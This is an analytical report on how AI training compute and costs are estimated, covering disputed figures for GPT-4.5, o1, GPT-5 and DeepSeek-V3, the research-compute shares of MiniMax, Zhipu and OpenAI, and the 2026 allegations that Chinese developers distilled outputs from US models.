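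Even a correct parameter count leaves the number of training tokens unknown. Developers can train a small model on a lot of text, or train it on a larger model's outputs. Epoch AI has argued that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably distilled from larger models. In that case, a low price would not indicate how much compute was used for the larger model.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates a model's parameter count from how well it answers questions about obscure facts. A model has to store a fact like the founding year of a minor museum in its parameters, because it can't work it out as it can the answer to a mathematics problem. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity, tested 93 open-weight models of known size, and fitted a line relating accuracy to the logarithm of the parameter count. A closed model's score on the same questions then gives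 an estimate of its size.

The resulting estimates can be wrong by about a factor of three in either direction. Post-training also seems to affect them. An April 2026 version of the results, which Thompson reproduces, puts Grok 3 at 2.1 trillion parameters and Grok 4 at 3.2 trillion, although xAI says both are based on a 3-trillion-parameter model.

In mixture-of-experts models, factual recall tracks total parameters better than active ones, but training compute depends on the active ones. The share of parameters used for each token is 3 per cent in DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 9 per cent in GLM-4.5, so not knowing a model's share adds at least another factor of three to the uncertainty in its compute estimate.

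### Why imputing compute from scores is circular

To compile a list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI searched leaderboards for models that scored at least as well as the weakest model known to have passed that threshold, which is a sensible way to find candidates. For some closed models, Epoch also imputes the training compute itself from benchmark scores.

A little algebra shows why such figures can't be used to measure efficiency. Suppose that a model's score S depends on its training compute C and its developer's efficiency E, where E is 1 for a typical developer:

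S = a + b × log₁₀(E × C)

The constants a and b come from models with known compute. An outsider who knows only the score has to assume that E is 1. Solving for compute then gives:

Estimated compute = 10^((S − a)/b) = E × C

If a developer is four times as efficient as usual, the estimate of its compute is four times too high. For a developer with relative efficiency E and actual compute C, what it achieved and the estimate both equal E × C, so dividing one by the other always gives an efficiency of 1.

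In an example with invented numbers, a typical developer needs 10²⁶ FLOP to reach a score of 60. Two US developers and one Chinese developer each release a model that scores 60, and the Chinese developer uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| | US developer A | US developer B |
|---|---|---|
| True compute | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| Imputed compute | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| True efficiency ratio, US to Chinese compute | 0.5 | 8 |
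| Ratio from imputed compute | 2 | 2 |

Developer A is twice as efficient as the Chinese developer, and developer B is one-eighth as efficient. Imputation gives the same estimate for both, because it compares the Chinese model with the models used to set a and b.

If those models are old, the estimate will also be too high, because training methods improve across the field. Imputing from models a year older would overstate the US developer's compute by a factor of about 2 to 6, making the Chinese developer appear more efficient than it is.

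Giving benchmark scores only part of the weight reduces the problem but does not remove it. If an analyst takes the geometric mean of a correct compute estimate based on chips and one imputed from scores, a developer with a true efficiency of 4 appears to have an efficiency of 2. Thompson's parameter estimates use benchmark scores as one of several inputs, so any compute figure based on them is partly circular.

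Li's method also starts from a score, but better training methods would not automatically make a developer's model appear bigger. Across 100 open-weight models with known release dates, Li found no clear change over time in how many obscure facts a model of a given size could recall.

### The tenfold disagreement over GPT-4.5

Mertens and colleagues use 10^27.6 (4.0 × 10²⁷) FLOP for GPT-4.5. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, the March 2026 paper on inference prices, uses 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Both papers took their figures from other people's databases.

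The lower figure, from Epoch AI, falls toward the top of the range calculated above from chips and running time.

The higher figure goes back to Thompson. Mertens and colleagues multiplied parameters by tokens, and for 16 models, mostly large closed ones, they took those numbers from Thompson's website, LifeArchitect.ai. The day after GPT-4.5 came out, Thompson (2025), in *The Memo*, put it at between 3 and 5.4 trillion parameters. The top of that range came from his earlier work on GPT-5, which he thought might be the same model. His website's page on that model, *GPT 5*, lists about 114 trillion training tokens. Together they give:

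6 × (5.4 × 10¹²) × (114 × 10¹²) = 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is 10^27.6, so Mertens and colleagues very probably used these two numbers or something close to them.

There are several reasons to doubt the result. Thompson based his estimate of 3 trillion parameters on the output price and supported it with GPT-4.5's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, so the estimate is partly circular. He also multiplied GPT-4's size by 10, citing OpenAI's statement that GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4's computational efficiency more than tenfold, but a gain in efficiency doesn't show how large a model is. His token count may not be independent of the parameter count, because it is 21 times as large and Thompson says he starts each token estimate from a ratio of tokens to parameters.

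The most important error is probably counting total parameters as active ones. Outside experts put GPT-4 at up to 1.8 trillion parameters, according to Fortune (2025), and Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* gives about 200 billion active parameters for GPT-4, or 11 per cent of that total. If the same share of GPT-4.5's parameters were active, the calculation above would give 4.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost the same as Epoch's figure. This could be a coincidence, since both inputs are guesses, but this error alone could explain the whole disagreement.

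The higher figure, 4.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is also too large for the hardware. Even running constantly at full 16-bit speed, 100,000 H100s would perform only 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 165 days. At a realistic 39 per cent utilisation, reaching the higher figure in that time would take about 730,000 H100s and cost 5.8 billion dollars, more than OpenAI's estimated spending on all training and research compute in 2024. Epoch's figure is therefore much more likely to be right.

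Mertens and colleagues recognised that the LifeArchitect figures were uncertain and repeated their analysis without them. They still found that scale was the main driver of progress at the frontier. But some of their headline numbers depend on the compute figure for GPT-4.5. They report that the compute of the top-scoring model grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 from Llama 2-70B to GPT-4.5. With Epoch's figure, it would have grown by a factor of about 480, and GPT-4.5 would appear ten times as efficient as it does in their data.

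### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in full in December 2024. Epoch AI's database lists o1's training compute as unknown, but a footnote in its *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is ten times Epoch AI's figure for DeepSeek-R1.

The guess assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that post-training added relatively little. It therefore depends mostly on GPT-4o's compute, which OpenAI has not published. In its work on OpenAI's spending, Epoch estimated GPT-4o's compute at 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the additional training for each reasoning model at 1 to 30 per cent of the base model's compute. Combining the extremes gives 1.0 to 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for o1, or 2.5 to 16 times the figure for R1.

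If o1 had a different base model, even that range could be wrong. Li's method gives estimates of about 3.5 trillion parameters for o1 and about 720 billion for GPT-4o. This is weak evidence that o1's base is larger than GPT-4o, because the error ranges overlap and o1's long reasoning may help it recall facts. Thompson and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI both estimated that o1 has about 200 billion parameters, which would be consistent with GPT-4o being its base.

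### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5, unlike earlier GPT models, used less training compute than its predecessor. Epoch's database lists GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a sixth of its figure for GPT-4.5.

The explanation is the new reinforcement learning methods used to train models to reason. Before late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch estimates that the new methods let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. If GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, as Epoch supposes for illustration, the new methods would have reduced the pre-training cost to $20 million and the total from $202 million to $22 million.

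OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI didn't do so because it lacked the time, training tasks and compute for the necessary experiments, and was under pressure from competitors, especially Anthropic in coding.

This argument supports the order of the two models better than the size of the gap. The factor of ten comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks, and the dollar figures are only illustrations. At $2 per H100-hour, $20 million would buy about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-5. Epoch grades that estimate "speculative", which allows for a true value anywhere from 2 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

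Epoch expected the drop to be temporary. By one estimate it cites, developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. Starting from 1 per cent of pre-training compute, post-training would match pre-training after eight months, and any further growth would noticeably raise total training compute. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

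### The 2026 flagships

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 but does not appear to have published its training compute, so outsiders can't check the prediction. Anthropic and Google don't appear to have published training compute for their latest Claude and Gemini models either. Most available estimates are of model size, not training compute. Li's method gives an estimate of 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 (range 3.2 to 28.7 trillion) and 5.3 trillion for Claude Opus 4.6 (range 1.8 to 15.6 trillion).

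Even when a company discloses a model's parameter count, as with Grok 5, the training compute remains uncertain. If Grok 5 uses between 3 and 11 per cent of its 6 trillion parameters for each token and trained on between 30 and 60 trillion tokens, its pre-training took between 3 × 10²⁵ and 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The upper estimate is about seven times the lower one, and neither includes post-training.

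A developer's hardware sets a rough upper limit on its training compute. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, was planned to hold about 400,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, each with about 2.5 times the peak 16-bit performance of an H100. Running all of them for 122 days at 39 per cent utilisation would provide about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The figure that Mertens and colleagues used for GPT-4.5 is therefore possible for a 2026 model, but not for one trained in 2024.

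It seems reasonable to assume that a 2026 flagship used at least as much compute as Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch projected from past growth that around 30 models would pass 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, which suggests that most flagships are well above this floor. With an upper limit of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the middle estimate is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which could be wrong by a factor of eight in either direction.

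## What the published training costs leave out

DeepSeek's figure of 5.6 million dollars covers a single training run. OpenAI's spending figures total billions of dollars a year and cover every training run and experiment. People have often divided one by the other, which makes DeepSeek look far more efficient than it was.

### Where the 5.6 million comes from

In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek multiplied its chip time by an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour:

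| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek said that its published training cost for V3 excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which developers change or remove one part of a design to see how much it contributes. The post-training figure is low partly because V3 learned some of its reasoning from a model in the R1 series, and the table omits the cost of training that model.

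DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours for V3 are more reliable than its reported dollar cost. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas for training cost to predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the reported total. But it priced those hours at only $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's figure, because it assumed a lower price per GPU-hour.

### How it became the cost of R1

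V3 drew fairly little public attention when it came out in December 2024. After DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 per cent, and many reports gave V3's cost as R1's. TweakTown's *DeepSeek misled the AI market*, for example, reported that DeepSeek had claimed to match OpenAI's o1 for $6 million. Others treated the figure as the company's whole budget. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* quotes an anonymous post, allegedly from a Meta employee, about an unknown Chinese company with a "5.5 million training budget".

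The figure also appears in research papers. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats a claim that $5.6 million was a fiftieth of the cost of comparable models, which implies they cost about $280 million each. The paper names GPT-4o as V3's direct competitor. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost $14 million to $72 million at 39 per cent utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, or 3 to 13 times the cost of V3.

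In September 2025, DeepSeek published a cost of $294,000 for R1 alone. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reported this as the cost of the model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that this is in addition to the roughly $6 million spent on V3, from which DeepSeek built R1. Together they come to $5.9 million. The $294,000 also excludes preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips, which *DeepSeek-R1* mentions.

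Some of the corrections overstated DeepSeek's training costs. TweakTown's headline put them in the billions, and Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* used an estimate of $1.6 billion in hardware spending to dispute that DeepSeek had trained its models cheaply. That estimate covers all the company's servers, most of which were not used for V3's final run.

### Costs outside the final run

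**Earlier models.** DeepSeek tested V3's main design ideas in V2, so V2's training was in effect a large experiment for V3. At $2 per GPU-hour, pre-training cost about $2.8 million for V2 and about $1.2 million for the older 67B model. V3 did not start from V2's weights, whereas Kimi K2.5 started from K2's. V2's compute therefore counts toward V3's development cost but not its training compute.

**Experiments and failed runs.** Developers usually test ideas on thousands of small models before a large run. In Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, guessed that V3's pre-training experiments took 2 to 4 times as much compute as DeepSeek reported for the model. If so, the final run was between a fifth and a third of the combined total. He based the guess on common practice, since DeepSeek had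 published nothing to check it against. His institute fine-tuned about 1,000 models to find a good post-training recipe for its Tülu 3 models, and only one of those runs would appear in a published compute figure.

*Olmo 3* (2025), from the same institute, gives a smaller example. For supervised fine-tuning, the team tried four learning rates at once, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. The four runs took about 37,000 GPU-hours in total, three quarters of which went into versions the team did not choose.

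Published research gives a lower bound on the compute used to develop new methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute used for experiments in the papers that introduced them. The experiments for FlashAttention, a widely used method for calculating attention faster, took 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 0.02 per cent of V3's training compute. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible amount. The true totals are higher, because researchers seldom report failed experiments and often need much more compute to confirm that an idea works at scale. Only five of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for V3 came from DeepSeek, so other organisations paid for much of the research behind the model.

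**Synthetic data.** DeepSeek counted 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000, for creating R1's fine-tuning data. It gave no such figure for V3.

*DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the research firm SemiAnalysis, compared the $6 million to a single item on a product's bill of materials. They believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They put its total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million.

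These figures cover much more than the cost of V3. DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of, and the two use them for trading and serving customers as well as for research. The servers also last for years, and V3's final run used only about 0.6 per cent of the time that 50,000 chips provide in one year. Adding the $1.6 billion to the $5.6 million would count some costs twice, because a rental price already covers the owner's hardware and electricity.

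Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had about 150 employees. Lambert counted 139 technical authors on the V3 report and thought that staff could easily cost over $10 million a year. He estimated that running DeepSeek for a year, including hardware, cost closer to $500 million.

Cloud computing for training made up about three quarters of MiniMax's research and development expenses in 2024, and staff and everything else made up the rest. The company's listing document gives its spending on this computing as 460.8 per cent of revenue. Revenue was $30.5 million, according to Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public*, so the computing cost about $141 million. Total research and development expenses were $189.0 million, according to a results statement carried by Kosmo, a Malaysian newspaper.

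| Cost | Estimate for DeepSeek | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| V3's final run | $5.6 million | DeepSeek's hours at $2 |
| Pre-training V2 and 67B | $4.0 million | DeepSeek's hours at $2 |
| V3's pre-training experiments | $11–22 million | Lambert's guess of 2 to 4 times the final run |
| Synthetic data for V3 | unknown | – |
| Staff | over $10 million a year | Lambert |
| Servers, for all purposes | $1.6 billion | Patel and colleagues |
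| Operating the servers | $944 million | Patel and colleagues |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some costs twice.

### Amodei's comparison

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek had not done for $6 million what cost US companies billions. He wrote that no larger model had contributed to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training, which had cost "a few $10M's". If that means $20 million to $50 million, Sonnet's final run cost 4 to 9 times as much as DeepSeek-V3's.

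Amodei thought this roughly matched the general trend. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given capability falls about fourfold a year, and that V3 was enough weaker than the leading US models to account for another factor of two. On those guesses, a model like V3 would cost about an eighth as much to train as US models from a year earlier. Amodei had an interest in the answer, since his company competes with DeepSeek and his essay defends export controls. His argument also depends on two rough guesses, but it does compare one model's training cost with another's.

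He also guessed that if DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion, its company-wide total was within a factor of 2 to 3 of what the major US companies had. He took the chip count from SemiAnalysis, so his essay is not independent evidence for it.

DeepSeek later disclosed that it trained R1 on 512 H800s, a quarter of the cluster that trained V3. This counts against the suggestion by Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had left R1's compute out of its first report because the figure would reveal more chips than it wanted to admit. Second Thoughts relayed an estimate that developing R1 had cost somewhere in the low millions of dollars, and possibly $10 million. That could still be right, because it includes experiments and the $294,000 figure does not. DeepSeek does not appear to have published its total research compute, so the best evidence on how much compute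 research takes comes from other companies.

### Final runs at MiniMax, Zhipu and OpenAI

In March 2026, Denain and Wu used MiniMax's and Zhipu's Hong Kong listing documents to compare each company's spending on research compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs behind its released models. They also included Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI.

| | MiniMax | Zhipu | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
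| Period of spending | Oct 2024 – Sep 2025 | Jul 2024 – Jun 2025 | 2024 |
| Research compute | $141 million | $216 million | $5 billion |
| Share spent on final runs | 22.6% | 12.3% | 9.6% |
| Implied cost of final runs | $32 million | $27 million | $480 million |

All three companies spent most of their research compute on something other than the models they released.

Developers pay for a model's compute some months before they release it, so Denain and Wu matched each period of spending with the models released one quarter later. For MiniMax, that meant all the models released in 2025. They converted FLOP to dollars using the utilisation ranges described earlier and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. If a company released both a base model and a fine-tuned version, they counted the base model's compute only once.

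Their MiniMax figure is easy to reproduce for the language models. At the middle values for utilisation and price, the estimated training cost is about $8 million for MiniMax-Text-01, $6 million for the extra training for M1, and $3 million for M2. The total of about $17 million is 12 per cent of $141 million.

Nearly all of the rest is Hailuo 02, a model that generates video. MiniMax did not disclose enough for a close estimate, so Denain and Wu gave Hailuo 02 a middle value of $18 million, with a 90 per cent range of $5 million to $51 million. They thought this reasonable because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue. MiniMax's share would run from 16 to 48 per cent across that range, with the language models held at $17 million.

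Without the Hailuo models, Denain and Wu estimate the share at 12.2 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 6.4 to 23.5. They call this a lower bound because it excludes Hailuo's final runs but still counts Hailuo's experiments in the research total. If Hailuo's share of research compute matched its 32.7 per cent share of revenue, excluding that compute too would raise the estimate to about 18 per cent.

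### How firm the shares are

Denain and Wu's total of $141 million for MiniMax may be wrong. They say it covers the twelve months to September 2025, but it matches MiniMax's spending in calendar year 2024. The listing document gives training costs as 266.5 per cent of revenue for January to September 2025. 前沿哨所's *MiniMax IPO Filing Deep Dive* (2025), a blog's summary of the filing, gives revenue of $53.4 million for those nine months, up 174 per cent on the year before. So MiniMax spent about $142 million in those nine months. By the same method, it spent about $37 million in the last quarter of 2024, the other three months of the period.

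The twelve-month total would then be about $180 million, and the share spent on final runs would fall from 22.6 to about 18 per cent. Leaving out Hailuo's final runs would reduce that share further, to just under 10 per cent, about the same as OpenAI's.

The research total for Zhipu is probably too low, because it covers only what the company paid outside suppliers for computing, and Zhipu also owns and leases some equipment. Including that equipment would push its share below 12.3 per cent. The conversion to dollars adds a larger error. The ranges for utilisation and price together could change Zhipu's share by a factor of about 1.7 either way, putting it anywhere from 7 to 21 per cent.

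OpenAI's share depends mostly on GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's estimates of cluster size, running time and price put that model's final run at about $390 million, roughly four fifths of the total for all released models. If OpenAI used a second cluster of the same size, its share would be 17 per cent instead of 9.6. The $5 billion total is also uncertain because it assumes that OpenAI was spreading its research compute costs over two years. If it was spreading them over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share 8 per cent.

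### Spending and FLOP

A dollar spent on experiments probably buys less arithmetic than a dollar spent on a final run. Chips sit idle between experiments, jobs fail, and researchers stop to fix bugs, whereas developers work hard to keep chips busy in a final run. Suppose that Zhipu's final runs reached 35 per cent utilisation and its other research 15 per cent, at the same price per GPU-hour. The final runs' share of FLOP would be:

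(12.3 × 0.35) / (12.3 × 0.35 + 87.7 × 0.15) = 25 per cent

A 12 per cent share of the spending could therefore be a quarter of the FLOP. Nobody outside these companies knows the utilisation of their experiments. If it differs between companies, two with the same share of spending could have quite different shares of FLOP.

### Whether followers experiment less

Most efficiency estimates compare final runs, because those are what outsiders can count. If s is the share of research compute that goes into final runs, then:

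ratio of research compute = ratio of final runs × (s for the Chinese developer / s for the US developer)

If the final training run accounts for the same share of total compute at both developers, the ratio of their final-run compute equals the ratio of their total compute. If that share is higher at the Chinese developer, comparing final runs understates how much less compute it needed overall.

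The share is probably higher at companies behind the frontier, because they can read published work, hear which ideas succeeded and skip many dead ends. They can also train on the outputs of stronger models. Second Thoughts quotes an unnamed speaker at a closed meeting in January 2025 who said that followers need only a tenth of the compute. Lambert likewise expected many teams to build models like o1 for a tenth of OpenAI's cost.

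The shares are weak evidence that followers save that much on experiments. For each dollar of final runs, OpenAI spent about $9.40 on other research compute, Zhipu $7.10 and MiniMax $3.40, or about $4.60 with the corrected total. If followers needed only a tenth as much experimentation as OpenAI for each dollar of final runs, they would spend about 94 cents on it, and final runs would be just over half of their research compute. A follower could also save a lot by training smaller models, but a comparison of final runs would already include that saving.

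More modest savings are quite possible. If a US model's final run took 5 times as much compute as a Chinese model's, the ratio for research compute would rise to 6.4 using Zhipu's share, 12 using MiniMax's published share, or about 9 using MiniMax's corrected total.

Three companies are too few to choose between these. The error ranges overlap, and MiniMax's lead over the other two mostly disappears without Hailuo. Shares for a single year also depend on timing, since a company that releases a large model that year will have a high share. None of the data come from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, whose models feature most in comparisons with the US. Applying the three published shares to DeepSeek-V3 would put its research compute between $25 million and $58 million, but DeepSeek may have worked quite differently.

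The published figures are also getting old. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* says that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, including the cost of serving users. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* reports research and development expenses of $296.9 million for the half-year, up 139 per cent, mainly because of training compute. MiniMax does not say how much of that went into final training runs.

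### The same boundary on both sides

A fair comparison has to count the same costs for both developers. Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI and Zhipu show how much this matters:

| OpenAI | Zhipu | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs, $480 million | Final runs, $27 million | 18 |
| All research compute, $5 billion | All research compute, $216 million | 23 |
| All research compute, $5 billion | Final runs, $27 million | about 190 |
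| Final runs, $480 million | All research compute, $216 million | 2.2 |

The first two ratios are close, but comparing costs with different boundaries makes the gap look 8 to 10 times larger or smaller. Even the first two ratios compare only spending and don't account for how capable the models were.

The error also distorts estimates of efficiency. In the earlier example of models A and B, the final runs took 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for an efficiency ratio of 5. If A's final run was 10 per cent of the US developer's research compute, the whole programme took 10²⁷ FLOP. Dividing that by the compute for the Chinese developer's final run gives a ratio of 50, although neither company's methods have changed.

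Much of the early reaction to DeepSeek made this mistake. V3's $5.6 million is about 1/900 of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. Lambert instead compared the GPU-hours that each developer reported for training V3 and Llama 3.1-405B, and Llama used about 11 times as many. Dividing DeepSeek's $1.6 billion in servers by the few tens of millions of dollars spent training Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be the opposite mistake, and would make DeepSeek look about 50 times less efficient than Anthropic.

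Which compute to count depends on the question. Lambert considered the final-run figure useful for judging how efficiently a model learns, but deceptive as the cost of producing the model. An estimate of compute efficiency should therefore count only the final run. Estimating how much compute a new company would need to build a model like V3 requires including research compute, because the company would have to run experiments too.

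Either way, the count has to treat base models consistently. Epoch AI's figures for o1 and R1, which differ tenfold, both include the base model. Comparing the o1 figure with only the training that DeepSeek added to V3 would give a ratio between 800 and 8,000.

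## How training on rival models' outputs affects the count

In distillation, a developer trains its model (the student) on text generated by another company's stronger model (the teacher). The student picks up abilities that the other company used compute to create, even though the developer never has the teacher's weights. The usual compute count includes only the student's training, so the student's developer looks more efficient than it would have been working alone.

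Suppose a developer would need 10²⁵ FLOP to reach some score unaided, but only 2.5 × 10²⁴ if it trained on a rival model's outputs. The count would show a fourfold gain in compute efficiency, although the developer may not have improved its methods.

### Probabilities and text

A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary before it picks the next one. Distillation originally meant training the student to match all of those probabilities. If the teacher gives token v the probability p(v) and the student gives it q(v), training minimises this sum over the whole vocabulary at each position:

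loss = −Σ p(v) × ln q(v)

A student that sees only the teacher's text knows which token t the teacher picked, but not how likely the others were. The loss is then:

loss = −ln q(t)

Suppose a teacher model assigns probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent to three possible next words. A student model with access to those probabilities learns all three figures at once. With only the text, it gets one of the words and needs many similar passages to learn the proportions. Averaged over enough text, the two methods teach the same thing, but training on text alone takes more tokens.

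A company that distils its own models has the probabilities they assign to each possible next token, and DeepSeek used these to merge its specialist models into V4. Customers of a closed model generally get only the generated text. The allegations against Chinese developers are about training on such text, and Epoch AI points out that calling this distillation stretches the term's original meaning.

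### The allegations and the replies

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) made the most detailed early accusation. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models, and that it had traced each campaign to the company responsible with high confidence. The exchanges concentrated on reasoning, coding and tool use. DeepSeek also allegedly had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning. A grade can be only a few tokens long, so the amount of text is a poor measure of how much a student model learns this way.

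Anthropic, which supports the chip controls, argued that the three companies' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from US models, and so doesn't show that the controls have failed. It published the number of exchanges but no measurement of how much they improved the Chinese models.

OpenAI and Google made similar disclosures that month, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from US models. The article argues for sanctions but concedes that the gain from any one campaign is hard to measure from outside.

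On 23 April, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy took up the accusation in a memorandum to federal agencies, which Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* lists as NSTM-4. According to Defense One (2026), the office wrote that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but seem comparable on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. If that is right, an estimate based on a few popular benchmarks will overstate the efficiency of these models.

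In June, Anthropic also accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting about 28 million responses from Claude (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). It later attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

In July, days after Kimi K3's release, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop the model. Randy Xia of Moonshot replied that Fable had come out only about 15 days before K3, and joked that training a frontier model in that time must be a Guinness record (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that outside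 researchers also pointed to the lack of evidence for Kratsios's claim.

In National Business Daily's *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (2026), Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited its architecture and training methods. He said one of these methods makes 20 trillion training tokens as effective as 40 trillion. The article also reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised K3's release, accepted that distillation could not account for the model's performance.

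Fifteen days is far too short to pre-train a model of K3's size, but long enough for a last round of fine-tuning. Training K3 on 4 billion tokens would take 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about two hours on 1,000 H800s at 35 per cent utilisation. Collecting the text can also be quick. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Xia's timeline therefore shows that most of K3's ability must have come from elsewhere, but it doesn't rule out that Moonshot used Fable.

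### The joint advisory

The US government made its fullest case on 8 September 2026, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), advisory AA26-251A. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu (as Z.AI) and StepFun. They said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also said distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement".

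They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of 5.6 million dollars misleading, because it leaves out the "true cost" of data obtained through distillation.

The advisory's list of distilled models doesn't fit that claim well. The agencies name 12 US models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after mid-2025, months after both V3 and R1. At most three of the 12, all from the GPT-4 family, were available before V3. DeepSeek could have used the others to train later updates such as V3.1 and V3.2, but the $5.6 million doesn't cover those updates.

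The agencies say that Moonshot trained K2 on outputs from GPT-4o and K3 on outputs from Claude Fable 5. They also list gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use, as a source of Moonshot's training data.

The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called the accusations groundless and attributed China's progress to self-reliance and openness to cooperation (Xinhua, *Spokesperson dismisses accusations that Chinese AI firms "copy" U.S. technologies*, 2026). She also said she had not read the specific reports (Global Times, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*, 2026).

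The commerce ministry was more specific, calling distillation a common and neutral technique that US companies use too, and saying that some US companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)). It mostly defended the practice. It rejected the charge of "industrial-scale" distillation but did not address the evidence about any particular company.

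On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

### How much text the allegations involve

For MiniMax, Epoch AI started from at least 10 million exchanges with Claude and used Nathan Lambert's suggestion of about 10,000 tokens per exchange:

10⁷ × 10⁴ = 10¹¹, or 100 billion tokens

Here is the same calculation with Anthropic's own counts for all four companies.

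| Developer | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Tokens at 10,000 each | Tokens at 1,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | 0.15 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion | 3.4 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | 13 billion |
| Alibaba (May–July 2026) | 151 million | 1.5 trillion | 150 billion |

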